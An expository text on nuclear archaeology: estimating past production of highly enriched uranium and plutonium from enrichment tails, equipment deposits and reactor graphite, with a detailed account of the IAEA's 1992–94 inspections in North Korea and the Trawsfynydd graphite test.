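The amount and enrichment of a plant's tails don't show whether it made HEU or LEU. Fetter (1993), in *Nuclear Archaeology*, gives the example of a tonne of tails with 0.2 per cent uranium-235, which could be left over from making either 5.5 kg of HEU at 93 per cent or 220 kg of LEU at 3 per cent. The plant's design isn't conclusive either, because an operator can convert a plant from one product to the other and inspectors might not notice. A state that wanted to hide HEU could therefore claim to have made an amount of LEU that would have used the same feed and separative work.

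### The uranium-234 in the tails

Fetter's way around this uses a third isotope, uranium-234, which makes up only about 54 parts per million of natural uranium.

An enrichment plant is a long series of stages called a cascade, and the feed enters part-way along it. From there, the enriching section passes the lighter gas towards the product, and the stripping section passes the heavier gas towards the tails. Mixing gases of different composition wastes separative work, so designers arrange for the streams that meet at a stage to have the same share of uranium-235. If uranium had only two isotopes, the tails would then be the same whatever the product was.

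Tails from HEU production contain less uranium-234, for the same amount of uranium-235, than tails from LEU production. Uranium-234 is lighter than uranium-235 and separates about a third more strongly, so the streams that mix in a cascade can't match in both isotopes. If they match in uranium-235, the gas returning from the second enriching stage contains less uranium-234 than the fresh feed it joins. This deficit grows with the length of the enriching section, which is longer for HEU than for LEU, and carries through to the tails.

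Fetter calculated the effect for natural uranium feed. With tails at 0.2 per cent uranium-235, or 2,000 parts per million, his figures give these ratios:

| Uranium-235 in the product | Uranium-234 in the tails (parts per million) | Ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-234 in the tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.27 | 242 |
| 3% (reactor fuel) | 7.19 | 278 |
| 20% | 6.52 | 307 |
| 90% (weapons-grade) | 6.405 | 312 |

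The ratio is about 12 per cent higher for weapons-grade uranium than for reactor fuel. If a state has declared only reactor fuel enriched to 3 per cent and an inspector finds a ratio of 312 in its tails, the declaration is probably false. The table also shows that the ratio hardly changes above 20 per cent enrichment, so it can reveal that a plant made HEU but is much less useful for telling whether the HEU was weapons-grade.

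To apply the method, an inspector would sample the tails cylinders and measure both isotopes with a mass spectrometer, an instrument that sorts atoms by mass. The inspector would also need to know the composition of the feed and the weight of the tails. Fetter suggests dating the tails as well. Uranium leaves a cascade almost free of its decay products, which then accumulate at a known rate, so the amount of protactinium-231 formed from uranium-235 gives the tails' age.

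Sharp (2013), in *Applications and Limitations of Nuclear Archaeology in Uranium Enrichment Plants*, estimated how precisely an inspector could calculate the output of a small plant with one feed and one product. Good mass spectrometers have errors of 0.1 per cent or less. With errors of 0.1 per cent and a known feed, the inspector could calculate the mass of product to within 1 per cent for LEU at 4 per cent, but only to within 13 per cent for HEU at 90 per cent. Most of the error for HEU comes from not knowing the exact enrichment. This has little effect on the estimate of uranium-235, because a smaller mass at higher enrichment contains nearly the same amount as a larger mass at lower enrichment. The inspector could still calculate the uranium-235 from the tails balance, as at Valindaba, if the tails have been measured properly.

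### What defeats the method

The share of uranium-234 in natural uranium varies. The isotope comes from the decay of uranium-238 through thorium and protactinium, and water can carry these intermediate elements out of the ore before the decay is complete. Fetter reports that uranium-234 concentrations can differ by more than 10 per cent from sample to sample, about as much as the difference the method relies on.

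The uranium-234 in the tails rises almost in proportion to the uranium-234 in the feed. A plant making weapons-grade uranium from feed with 12 per cent more uranium-234 than usual would therefore leave tails with the same uranium-234 content as a plant making reactor fuel from ordinary feed. Whether this matters depends on how much the uranium-234 content of natural uranium varies, and Sharp gives two ranges. One, from the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, is 50 to 59 atoms per million, a spread of 18 per cent. A later analysis of samples from many mines suggests 51 to 54, a spread of 6 per cent.

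Sharp simulated thousands of sets of tails to see what an inspector could conclude without knowing the feed. With the narrow range of possible feeds, the inspector could always tell reactor fuel at 4 per cent from HEU at 93 per cent. With the wide range, the inspector misidentified about a quarter of the possible cases of each kind. A sample of the ore or of the declared product would narrow the range. Fetter also points out that a small programme probably used feed from the same source for both kinds of product, in which case the difference between two batches of tails would still be detectable.

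The problem is worse for large programmes, because their tails seldom come from one feed and one product. If an operator draws off LEU part-way along a cascade that is making HEU, the tails have an intermediate ratio that fits more than one production history. In the United States, the plants at Portsmouth and Oak Ridge made most of the HEU from LEU that a third plant, at Paducah, had already enriched. Paducah often used uranium that had been through a reactor. Operators later put more than half of the relevant Paducah tails, and substantial portions of the tails from the other two plants, back into the cascades to extract more uranium-235, often after mixing tails from different sources, and this erased the original ratios.

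Some of the remaining evidence is also disappearing. In 2008 the United States completed two plants to convert about half a million tonnes of tails into a more stable oxide. The conversion should not change the isotopes, but the chemical processing will probably make the tails very hard to date. Sharp expected useful measurements of the American tails to be nearly impossible within twenty years. He doubts that the method can verify American or Russian HEU production, though he thinks checks on the surviving tails are still worth investigating.

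A state can also remove cylinders. Fetter was not very worried about this in large programmes, since hiding the tails from a tenth of American HEU production would mean hiding 100,000 tons of depleted uranium. But the quantities are much smaller for a single weapon. With tails at 0.2 per cent, producing one significant quantity of HEU leaves about 5 tonnes of uranium in the tails, roughly half of what a large American cylinder holds.

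Sharp answers that missing tails leave a gap in the dates, so inspectors know which year's records to examine for a false shutdown. If the state claimed to have made LEU that year, it would have to account for several tonnes of it.

Hiding part of every year's tails would be harder to detect. Sharp argues that the plant's capacity limits how much HEU a state could conceal this way. If inspectors know the capacity to within 10 per cent, a state with a plant like South Africa's could hide only about 5 kg of HEU a year, or some 35 kg over seven years. He considers this well short of the 55 kg in a South African weapon. It is still more than one significant quantity, and Sharp concedes that inspectors could rarely determine a plant's capacity that precisely from evidence the state could not have falsified.

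Finally, a state could blend tails to disguise HEU production. Sharp calculates that two parts of tails from making 93 per cent HEU, mixed with one part of tails from enriching uranium to 1 per cent, look like the tails from making 4 per cent reactor fuel. Fetter's table supports this, since the mixture has about 7.03 parts per million of uranium-234, compared with 7.02 for tails from a 4 per cent product. However, dating the mixture would give odd results unless both parts were the same age, and the state would have 50 per cent more tails to explain. It would probably also need a second, undeclared plant to supply the 1 per cent tails.

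### Deposits inside the equipment

If the tails are gone or untrustworthy, the equipment may still hold some evidence. *The Future of Nuclear Archaeology* (Wood, Reid and colleagues, 2014) reviews the American research. After Fetter's paper, the US Department of Energy funded a feasibility study by PNNL, with support from the Oak Ridge enrichment site. The study found a promising signal for plutonium in reactor graphite, but no trace that could readily be used to infer a plant's HEU production history. The department put its resources into the plutonium method, and active research on HEU stopped for years.

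PNNL later returned to the problem and concentrated on corrosion. Uranium hexafluoride gas corrodes the surfaces it touches and leaves a thin layer that contains uranium. The layer's average isotopic composition could indicate the average enrichment of the gas, and its composition at different depths could show whether the plant switched from one product to another. In one test, PNNL exposed a sample to two batches of depleted uranium gas in succession and then analysed the layer by depth. The two compositions had partly mixed but became distinct further down.

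By 2014 the laboratory had a proof of principle for two of the six signals it was considering. It was still developing a third, which uses the thickness of the corrosion layer to estimate how long the surface was exposed. The other three, based on decay products that collect in a centrifuge's wall and corrosion layer, were only concepts. Wood and colleagues warn that a corrosion layer may saturate, after which more gas leaves no further trace. They could not yet say how accurately such measurements would estimate HEU production.

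Most of this work concerned centrifuges, but the older military plants mainly used gaseous diffusion, which pushes the gas through porous membranes. Philippe and Glaser (2014), in *Nuclear Archaeology for Gaseous Diffusion Enrichment Plants*, note that the last such plant closed in 2013 and that plants being decommissioned contain large amounts of deposited uranium particles. They modelled how these particles build up in the membranes and assessed techniques for inferring a plant's history from them. Their calculations are for a reference plant, so someone would still need to test the method on a real plant whose history is known.

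### Radiation damage in plastic seals

Connick, Hirst and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology looked for radiation damage in PTFE (Teflon), a plastic that can be used for gaskets between pieces of enrichment equipment (*Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction*, 2021). They consider the corrosion methods too delicate and too sensitive to temperature and water vapour.

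Uranium in the gas emits alpha particles (helium nuclei), which penetrate about 20 micrometres into the plastic. Uranium-234 decays so much faster than the other isotopes that it emits about 85 per cent of the alpha radiation from uranium enriched to 4 per cent, and about 97 per cent at 93 per cent. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-234 along with that of uranium-235, so highly enriched gas is much more radioactive than reactor-grade gas.

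The alpha particles break the long molecular chains in PTFE. Shorter chains pack into crystals more easily, so when the plastic melts and cools again, more of it crystallises and it releases more heat, which a calorimeter can measure. The first melting depends partly on how the plastic was made and stored. Melting erases this thermal history but does not repair the broken chains, so the group melted and cooled each sample once, then compared the samples using a second cycle of heating and cooling.

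The group did not use uranium gas. They fired helium ions from an accelerator at discs of commercial PTFE film, 50 micrometres thick. The four exposures ranged from 100 million to 100 billion ions per square centimetre, with 12 discs at each exposure and 20 unexposed discs for comparison. By the paper's own formula, this is about 0.016 to 16 kilograys in the layer that the ions reach. (A kilogray is 1,000 joules of absorbed energy per kilogram.)

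The group then used a model of a centrifuge plant's pipework to estimate what a gasket would receive in a year, and read the corresponding heat from a curve through the measurements:

| Uranium in the pipe for one year | Heat released on recrystallising (joules per gram) |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Enriched to 5% | 20.5 |
| Enriched to 20% | 22.9 |
| Enriched to 90% | 27.3 |

The differences are statistically significant. On this basis Connick and colleagues claim a sensitivity better than one weapon's quantity of HEU.

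That claim depends on the model as well as the measurements. The radiation a gasket absorbs depends on the enrichment and pressure of the gas, the width of the pipe and the length of exposure, so it is not a direct record of how many kilograms flowed past. The model assumes a pipe 5 cm wide at a particular pressure, and inspectors would need the same details for the real plant.

A single gasket also can't distinguish a little HEU from a lot of LEU. The paper estimates that a plant would have to make about 280 times as much 5 per cent uranium as 90 per cent uranium to give the gasket the same exposure, which would be hard to overlook. A second gasket from elsewhere in the cascade should distinguish the two cases, since the gas there had a different enrichment.

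To make forgery harder, the group cut five other irradiated samples into slices about a micrometre thick. The heat was about 30 joules per gram in the slices that the ions had reached and about 12 in the deeper ones. (These figures are lower than the earlier ones because this instrument cools the plastic much faster.) The deep part of an old gasket can therefore serve as the unexposed comparison for its surface, which matters because the properties of PTFE vary even within one sheet. A forger who used an ion beam to fake an exposure would leave a different depth profile from uranium gas, though the group showed this only by simulation.

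The experiment did not include a gasket from a real plant. Plant gaskets accumulate their dose over years in contact with a corrosive gas, and operators may have replaced some of them. Gaseous diffusion plants, which made most of the existing weapons-grade uranium, run at higher pressure, so gaskets there would receive higher doses than those in the experiment. The paper suggests that the method might work there but does not test it. No later preprint seems to report a test on plant gaskets, though one may exist elsewhere or remain unpublished.

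### How uncertain the world's HEU stock is

The usual estimates of world stocks come from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) estimates that the world had about 1,240 tonnes of unirradiated HEU at the start of 2025, with less than 8 tonnes under international safeguards. It gives no margin of error for the total. According to IPFM's *Fissile material stocks*, the weapon figures for the United States and Britain are based on official data, while the other estimates of military stocks are non-governmental, "often with large uncertainties".

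Connick and colleagues cite the panel's 2015 margin of plus or minus 120 tonnes for past production, which appears to be the latest published. They equate 120 tonnes with about 5,000 nuclear weapons. That amount is about a tenth of today's stock.

Nearly all of the 120-tonne margin of error in the world estimate for highly enriched uranium comes from Russia, whose past production is unverified. Wood and colleagues give the same margin for Russia alone, based on analyst Pavel Podvig's estimate that the Soviet Union and Russia produced about 1,250 tonnes. The margins for France and China are 6 and 4 tonnes, so the combined margin is still about 120 tonnes if the three errors are independent. The American and British accounts include no statistical error, so the true world margin is probably somewhat larger.

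Most of the Russian margin comes from uncertainty about how much separative work the plants did. Podvig put the total at 400 million units, with an uncertainty of 5 per cent that corresponds to about 100 tonnes of HEU. Uncertainty about how the plants divided this work between HEU and LEU raises the margin to about 110 tonnes, and uncertainty about the uranium-235 in the tails raises it to about 120.

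Wood and colleagues calculate that even perfect uranium-235 measurements of the Russian tails would remove only 7 to 10 tonnes of the error, though they leave out what uranium-234 might add. Measuring the plants' separative work to within 1 per cent would cut the error to about 45 tonnes. Adding perfect tails data would cut it to about 20 tonnes, or some 700 significant quantities. Wood and colleagues mention that Podvig had a newer, unpublished estimate with an error close to 45 tonnes, but the panel still published an error of 120 tonnes in 2015.

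Using up or diluting HEU does not shrink this margin of error, because the error in the production total carries over to whatever remains. In the figures that Wood and colleagues use, 120 tonnes is about 10 per cent of what Russia's plants produced, but 16 per cent of the 737 tonnes Russia still held.

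## North Korea, 1992: laboratory samples that contradicted the declaration

The IAEA found signs within about two months of inspections that North Korea's declaration of its plutonium was wrong, but it never established by how much.

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 and should have concluded a safeguards agreement within 18 months, but its agreement entered into force only on 10 April 1992. By then it had been running a reactor at Yongbyon, about 100 km north of Pyongyang, for six years without inspectors. The reactor ran on natural uranium, used graphite to slow the neutrons, and produced 20 to 30 megawatts of heat. North Korea described it as an experimental power station producing 5 megawatts of electricity. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer 1997) notes that Britain had used essentially the same type of reactor in the 1950s to make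 plutonium for its first warheads.

### Ninety grams from one campaign

North Korea sent its initial report on 4 May 1992. Besides the reactor and two larger ones under construction, it listed a "Radiochemical Laboratory", a building 180 metres long and six storeys high. Blix, the IAEA's director general, toured it that month and found it about 80 per cent complete, with some 40 per cent of the equipment installed. He said it would undoubtedly count as a reprocessing plant once finished.

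His hosts told him that they had separated plutonium there only once, in the spring of 1990, from damaged fuel rods. Albright (1994) reports in *North Korean Plutonium Production* that they declared the rods had contained about 130 grams of plutonium, of which they recovered 90 and lost 40 to waste and equipment. He calculates that this corresponds to about 70 rods, from a reactor designed to hold about 8,000. The officials also mentioned a few grams from a 1975 experiment with fuel from a Soviet-supplied research reactor.

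If this was true, North Korea had roughly a ninetieth of a significant quantity. It also seemed willing to let inspectors check. That May, the Los Angeles Times (1992) quoted a spokesman for the country's atomic energy ministry, who promised that if inspectors wanted to see facilities outside the agreement, "we'll open them".

### Dating the plutonium with americium

The inspectors sampled the declared plutonium and the waste. They also wiped surfaces in and around the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers turned purified plutonium solution into oxide. The IAEA had adopted wipe sampling from its work in Iraq after the Gulf War, and laboratories could detect a few femtograms (millionths of a billionth of a gram) of plutonium.

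Reactor plutonium contains a little plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Americium is a different element, so chemical purification removes it, and fresh plutonium starts with almost none. Americium-241 itself has a half-life of more than 400 years, so over a few years practically all of it stays in the sample. Two relations therefore hold, where t is the time in years since separation:

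plutonium-241 at separation = plutonium-241 now + americium-241 now

plutonium-241 now = plutonium-241 at separation × 2^(−t / 14.3)

Together they give the age:

t = (14.3 / ln 2) × ln(1 + americium-241 / plutonium-241)

If a sample has one atom of americium-241 for every ten of plutonium-241, the ratio is 0.10 and t is 20.6 × 0.0953, or just under two years. After one year the ratio would be about 0.05, and after three years about 0.16. (These are worked examples, not the IAEA's measurements. Albright's paper uses a half-life of 13.2 years, which would make a two-year-old sample look about two months younger.)

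The IAEA's results pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. Measurement error alone is very unlikely to explain this spread if there was only one campaign, because a 10 per cent error in a ratio of 0.10 shifts the estimated separation date by only about two months.

Chemistry could cause more serious dating errors. Plutonium looks older than it is if it still contains some americium from before purification or a trace of much older material. Either might make plutonium purified in 1990 appear to date from 1989, but not from 1991. Solvents might make it look younger, because in theory they could remove more americium than plutonium, and the operators had used them to clean the inside of the glove boxes. Albright reports that the IAEA found the same kind of inconsistency in samples taken nearby, where nobody had used solvents.

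Purifying plutonium again resets its measured age, so reworking the 1990 product a year later would give a date of 1991 without any new fuel, though North Korea does not seem to have done this. The dates alone therefore show only that somebody purified plutonium on several occasions. They can't show how much, because a gram and ten kilograms purified on the same day have the same ratio.

### Product and waste from different fuel

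The other mismatch concerned which fuel the plutonium came from. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium-239 captures another neutron and becomes plutonium-240. Chemical separation doesn't change the proportions of these isotopes, so the recovered plutonium and the traces left in the waste should have the same isotopic composition if they come from the same rods.

The share of plutonium-240 in the waste samples and the glove boxes differed from the share in the plutonium that North Korea had presented. Albright later recalled in a talk that even one waste tank did not match another. Reworking old product could not explain these differences, because purification does not change the proportions of plutonium isotopes.

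In April 1993, Blix told the UN Security Council that the declared plutonium and the declared waste were "like two gloves which don't match" (IAEA 1993). He said there should therefore be other plutonium that matched the declared waste, and other waste that matched the declared plutonium.

The isotopes also suggested that the fuel had been irradiated more heavily than North Korea claimed. More heavily irradiated fuel contains more plutonium, so this was further evidence of a larger total.

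None of these findings gave a quantity either. IAEA inspectors considered two scenarios. If North Korea had reprocessed extra fuel from the small research reactor, the undeclared plutonium would be a few tens of grams at most. If it had taken extra rods from the 5-megawatt reactor, the amount might be several kilograms.

### North Korea's explanations

North Korea denied having separated any more plutonium and gave technical reasons for the differences. It said that waste from the 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste and changed its composition. It also argued that the IAEA had misjudged the irradiation of the fuel, because the control rods had suppressed the neutrons on one side of the reactor during its first years and made conditions in the core uneven.

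Both explanations are physically possible. Burn-up, the energy produced per tonne of fuel, is several times higher in the middle of such a core than near the edge even when the reactor runs normally. Albright writes that some American and IAEA officials thought North Korea's account of how it had run the reactor, if accepted, would resolve a few of the inconsistencies.

The glove box samples were harder to explain. North Korea began building the Radiochemical Laboratory around 1987, so waste from a 1975 experiment might have reached its tanks but had no obvious way into the glove boxes, which were for finished plutonium. Plant operating records could have settled much of the argument about irradiation, but North Korea provided few, whereas South Africa had given its inspectors many years of them.

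### The hidden waste sites

As Blix pointed out, a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, but the waste is much harder to hide. He estimated that each kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. At that rate, the declared 90 grams would have left 18 cubic metres, and one significant quantity would have left 1,600. Finding and sampling the missing waste was therefore the best way to determine whether North Korea had produced grams or kilograms of plutonium.

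In the autumn of 1992 the IAEA received American satellite photographs of two places at Yongbyon that looked like waste stores. One was a building about 150 metres east of the Radiochemical Laboratory. Two IAEA officials had visited it on 14 September, when their hosts told them it had one storey and they saw only military equipment. The photographs, taken at different stages of construction, showed a lower storey that builders had later hidden behind banks of earth, and two trenches that suggested pipes from the laboratory.

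The other was an outdoor site with a pattern of round and square holes, typical of the waste stores for Soviet research reactors. Blix compared it to one the IAEA knew at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Somebody had covered it with earth, removed the road and planted trees and shrubs. A US official told Albright that the camouflage dated from shortly before inspections began, but Blix described the covering as under way that autumn, after inspections had started.

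North Korea's minister of atomic energy did not at first refuse another visit, but no permission came. On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection, which the IAEA had never before sought at an undeclared site. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), Blix asked for access to both sites and to historical records, and for permission to take samples at the sites. The IAEA's governing board looked at the photographs in closed session and on 25 February called the access "essential and urgent".

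North Korea replied that both sites were military and had nothing to do with its nuclear work. It called the photographs fabrications by the United States, a "belligerent party", and argued that if it opened one military site the Americans would demand another. It also objected to Team Spirit, a large military exercise that the United States and South Korea had just resumed. On 12 March it gave notice that it would leave the NPT.

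The complaint about the photographs has some merit, since the IAEA could not have collected them itself and they came from an adversary of the state under inspection. But the laboratory inconsistencies had emerged in July, before the agency saw the photographs. The photographs showed inspectors where to look for waste they had already inferred from the samples. The IAEA had also shown that a visit could clear a site when its officials went to another suspect location at Yongbyon on 11 September, concluded that it was not nuclear, and dropped it.

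The refusal does not prove that the sites held waste, because a state that expects an attack has other reasons to keep foreigners out of military buildings. But it left the IAEA without the one measurement that could have bounded the quantity. On 1 April the board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council, which on 11 May called on North Korea to comply. A month later, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1993) reports that when an IAEA team came to Pyongyang in September, officials demanded an apology and would not discuss the sites.

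### The core that inspectors could not read

The fuel still in the reactor was another record of its past operation. North Korea maintained that, apart from the damaged rods, this fuel was the original load from 1986. If North Korea had secretly replaced much of it, the removed rods could have supplied kilograms of plutonium.

The average burn-up of the core could not show whether the fuel had been loaded in 1986 or 1989. Albright's middle estimate of the fuel's burn-up in 1994 corresponds to about 1,200 days at full power. To reach this, the reactor would have had to run at full power for about 40 per cent of the time since 1986 or about 65 per cent of the time since 1989, and both were credible.

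The pattern of burn-up across the core was more informative. In an original core, burn-up should fall from the centre to the edge in a way that fits the reactor's design. A rod loaded three years later would have a lower burn-up than an older rod beside it. The IAEA therefore wanted to set aside a few hundred rods from specific positions under seal and measure them later. It had explained this to North Korea in February 1993.

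On 12 May 1994 North Korea told the IAEA that it had started unloading fuel. It let inspectors watch but not select rods. In talks from 25 to 27 May it offered samples from the storage pond instead, and the IAEA refused. A lightly irradiated rod in a pond may be a late replacement or may have spent eight years at the edge of the core, and nobody can tell which without knowing its position in the core.

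North Korea had earlier estimated that removing the fuel would take two months. Using a new, faster machine and working around the clock, it had removed almost half by 27 May. The IAEA proposed three other procedures and found no technical or safety reason against any of them, but North Korea accepted none. In early June, Blix reported that the IAEA had lost the chance to select rods. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994) calls the loss "irreversible".

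The speed looks like a deliberate attempt to destroy evidence, though it could also have been meant to put pressure on the United States, with which North Korea was negotiating. An honest state would have gained from a measurement that confirmed its account. North Korea's behaviour was therefore evidence against its declaration, but it can't be used to estimate how many kilograms of material were undeclared.

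### From 90 grams to 13 kilograms

Outside estimates began with a long reactor shutdown that US officials had seen in 1989. Les Aspin, the defence secretary, said in December 1993 that it had lasted 100 days, but another official later told Albright that it was closer to 70.

Albright estimated how much fuel North Korea could have removed in 70 days by comparing its reactor with the British ones at Calder Hall. With one unloading machine working at the British rate, and allowing time to load new fuel, it could have replaced a half to two-thirds of the core. With a second machine, it might have replaced the whole core, as the pace of unloading in 1994 showed. He therefore assumed a range of 25 to 50 tonnes.

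The IAEA's samples supplied the other half of the sum. They contained slightly more than 97.5 per cent plutonium-239, which for this type of reactor implies 0.27 to 0.30 kg of plutonium in each tonne of fuel:

25 to 50 tonnes × about 0.285 kg per tonne = about 7 to 14 kg

If the plant recovered 90 per cent, North Korea had 6 to 13 kg of separated plutonium, enough for one or perhaps two weapons.

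The isotopes in this calculation were measured, but the tonnage is only what North Korea could have unloaded in the time. For the core to contain 14 kg of plutonium by 1989, the top of the range, the reactor would also have had to run at full power about 55 per cent of the time, but a US official said it had worked poorly for its first year and a half. His estimate of the average burn-up implies about 10 kg in the entire core.

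American agencies reached similar figures. *North Korea's Nuclear Program*, from the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental organisation that tracked nuclear arsenals, gives 6 to 8 kg for the State Department and 8 to 9 kg for the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. South Korean, Japanese and Russian analysts gave much higher figures. The American figures probably aren't independent of Albright's, since they rest on the same shutdown. Albright warned that official estimates might be too high, because nobody wanted to be the one who had underestimated.

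The lower bound remained the declared 90 grams. The laboratory evidence makes that exact figure very hard to believe, but a few hundred grams would fit the dates and the isotopes as well as 10 kg would. Lewis, an American arms control analyst, reaches much the same judgement in a later review, *North Korean Reprocessing Campaigns*. He finds the anomalies, the shutdown and the camouflaged site suspicious, but sees no proof that North Korea had a bomb's worth of plutonium before 2002.

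### Verification postponed

By the summer of 1994 the United States was more concerned about the fuel in the pond than about the disputed plutonium. Albright estimated that the fuel contained about 25 kg of plutonium, give or take 8, enough for four or five weapons if North Korea separated it. In October the two countries signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium facilities in return for fuel oil and two modern power reactors. North Korea would have to satisfy the IAEA about its initial report only when a significant part of the reactor project was complete, which observers expected to take at least five to seven years. Fischer thinks the United States decided it could accept not knowing how much plutonium North Korea had already separated, so long as it separated no more.

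The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) lists 17 rounds of technical talks without progress on the key issues. In September 2000 the agency estimated that it would need three to four years to verify North Korea's initial report of May 1992, but North Korea would not discuss a plan for the work. The Framework collapsed in late 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of a secret enrichment programme, and on 27 December North Korea ordered the inspectors to leave. The IAEA had still not verified the initial report, and the operating records that North Korea handed over in 2008 did not establish how much plutonium it had produced.

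## Trawfynydd and after: estimating a reactor's plutonium from its materials

When North Korea unloaded its reactor in 1994, inspectors lost the fuel as evidence of past production, but the graphite around it stayed in the core. Operators normally leave the graphite blocks there for the reactor's whole life, so the neutrons that made plutonium in the fuel, including fuel removed decades ago, also passed through the graphite and changed its trace elements.

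In the 1990s researchers at PNNL used this effect to develop the graphite isotope ratio method, which uses small samples of a reactor's graphite to estimate how much plutonium the reactor has made. They tested it on a power reactor at Trawsfynydd in Wales (some papers spell it Trawfynydd). The method is the best tested in nuclear archaeology. Attempts to cover other reactor types, or to work from waste instead of the reactor, are much less advanced.

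### From a trace of boron to a neutron count

Plutonium forms when uranium-238 captures neutrons, so the amount depends on the neutron fluence, the total number of neutrons that have passed through each square centimetre of a material. Many parts of a reactor change with fluence, but it is hard to find one that has never been replaced and whose original composition is known.

In *Graphite Isotope Ratio Method Development Report* (1999), Reid, Morgan and colleagues explain how PNNL chose which reactor material to measure. Operators routinely replace control rods and coolant pipes, so these parts may have been exposed to neutrons for only part of the reactor's life. Shielding stays in place, but measurements at a French reactor showed that the number of neutrons reaching it varies too much from place to place. PNNL therefore chose the graphite, but could not use its carbon, because nitrogen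 in the core also turns into carbon when it absorbs neutrons, and some reactors are cooled with carbon dioxide.

Even highly purified graphite contains traces of other elements, such as boron, calcium and titanium. Their concentrations vary between manufacturers, between batches and even within one block, so nobody can say how much boron a particular sample contained in 1960. But the proportions of an element's isotopes are nearly the same everywhere in nature, and purification does not change them, except in very light elements such as lithium. Comparing two isotopes of the same element therefore removes the need to know the original concentration.

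Natural boron has about four atoms of boron-11 for every atom of boron-10. Boron-10 absorbs neutrons very readily and turns into other elements, while boron-11 hardly absorbs any. The ratio of boron-11 to boron-10 therefore rises with the fluence Φ:

ratio = 4 × e^(σΦ)

Here σ is boron-10's absorption cross-section, a measure of how readily it absorbs neutrons in that reactor. Solving for the fluence gives:

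Φ = ln(ratio / 4) / σ

If a sample has eight atoms of boron-11 for every atom of boron-10, half of its original boron-10 is gone, however much boron it had at the start.

### Which isotopes are suitable

De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt (2021), in *Verifying North Korea's Plutonium Production with Nuclear Archaeology*, give six conditions for a usable pair of isotopes:

- Both are stable or decay very slowly, so that the ratio depends on neutrons and not on time.
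- At least one of them absorbs neutrons to a noticeable degree.
- Both belong to the same element, so that nature fixes the starting ratio.
- Other elements in the reactor do not produce either isotope in significant amounts.
- The element is not a noble gas, which could leak out of the sample.
- The sample contains enough of the element to measure.

A pair that meets all six conditions may still be a poor choice for a particular reactor, because the ratio may change too little, or may have stopped changing. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt express this as a sensitivity factor, S. If R is the measured ratio and Δ marks an error, then:

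ΔΦ / Φ = (1 / S) × (ΔR / R), where S = |dR/dΦ| × Φ / R

In words, the relative error in the fluence is the relative error in the ratio divided by S. The factor is roughly the percentage by which the ratio changes when the fluence changes by 1 per cent, so a large S is good. For boron, the formula in the previous section gives S = σΦ, which is the same as ln(R / 4). If a laboratory measures the ratio to within 1 per cent, the fluence errors are:

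| Boron-11 atoms per boron-10 atom | Sensitivity factor | Error in the fluence |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | 0.10 | 10.5% |
| 8 | 0.69 | 1.4% |
| 40 | 2.30 | 0.4% |

Boron is thus a poor indicator at first but becomes a good one as the reactor runs. The 1 per cent then becomes harder to achieve as the boron-10 runs out. Reid and colleagues write that in a high-power reactor like those at Hanford, the American plutonium site, boron-10 falls below measurable amounts within a few years.

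Other pairs are unsuitable because their ratio levels off. Samarium-148 becomes samarium-149 when it captures a neutron, and further neutrons destroy the samarium-149. Once these rates are equal, the ratio barely changes however long the reactor runs. The sensitivity factor then falls towards zero, and the error in the estimated fluence grows without limit.

Investigators need a rough idea of the reactor's power and running time before they choose which element in the graphite to measure. Titanium's isotope ratios change slowly, so it suits reactors that ran hard for many years. Boron and uranium are better for short or low-power operation. Uranium is especially useful because neutrons turn some of it into uranium-236 and plutonium inside the graphite, which gives investigators several ratios to check against each other. Forgery is also harder, because a state that put doctored material in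 the core would have to get all the ratios right.

Reid and colleagues tested uranium by irradiating ten small graphite samples in a research reactor in Missouri. The graphite contained only a few parts per billion of uranium, but that was enough to measure. The ratios from eight samples agreed well with the calculations, though somewhat less well for the rarer plutonium isotopes. The other two samples had apparently picked up uranium from the building where the graphite had been stored, even though the team had machined off the surface. Such contamination is presumably a bigger danger at a site that has handled uranium for decades.

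### Ninety samples from Trawsfynydd

By 1994 PNNL had shown that the measurements worked on old graphite from Hanford and from France. It then needed to test them on a whole reactor whose plutonium production somebody else knew. Britain was starting to decommission the Trawsfynydd power station and offered samples from Unit II, a gas-cooled reactor that used natural uranium and graphite.

The operator, Nuclear Electric, supplied the reactor's design and its fuel and operating history, but withheld the plutonium total until the estimate was finished. PNNL's *Trawsfynydd Plutonium Estimate* describes this as an estimate under blind conditions. The work, which ran from 1995 to 1997, went as follows:

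1. The team took 90 samples from known positions next to the fuel, each about half a centimetre across and a centimetre long.
2. It separated the titanium from each sample and measured the ratio of titanium-49 to titanium-48.
3. It used a computer model of the fuel and graphite to convert each ratio into grams of plutonium per centimetre of the neighbouring fuel.
4. It fitted a smooth curve through the 90 local values, calculated the average for the whole core and multiplied this by the total length of fuel.

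The third step estimates plutonium from the ratio without first calculating the fluence. It requires information about the fuel because plutonium also absorbs neutrons, and much of it then splits. The longer the fuel stays in the reactor, the less plutonium remains for each neutron that has passed through, so an operator who replaces the fuel more frequently gets more plutonium for the same change in the titanium.

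The fourth step matters because neutrons escape from the edges of the core. According to Reid and colleagues, the neutron flux at the edge is roughly a quarter of that at the centre, with a cosine-like curve in between. The average flux along a line with that profile is about 73 per cent of the peak, so an inspector who sampled only the centre would overstate production along that line by more than a third.

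The estimate was 3.63 tonnes of plutonium, with a standard error of 5.2 per cent. It was within 0.3 per cent, or about 11 kg, of the production in the operator's records (Wood, Reid and colleagues, 2002, *Establishing Confident Accounting for Russian Weapons Plutonium*).

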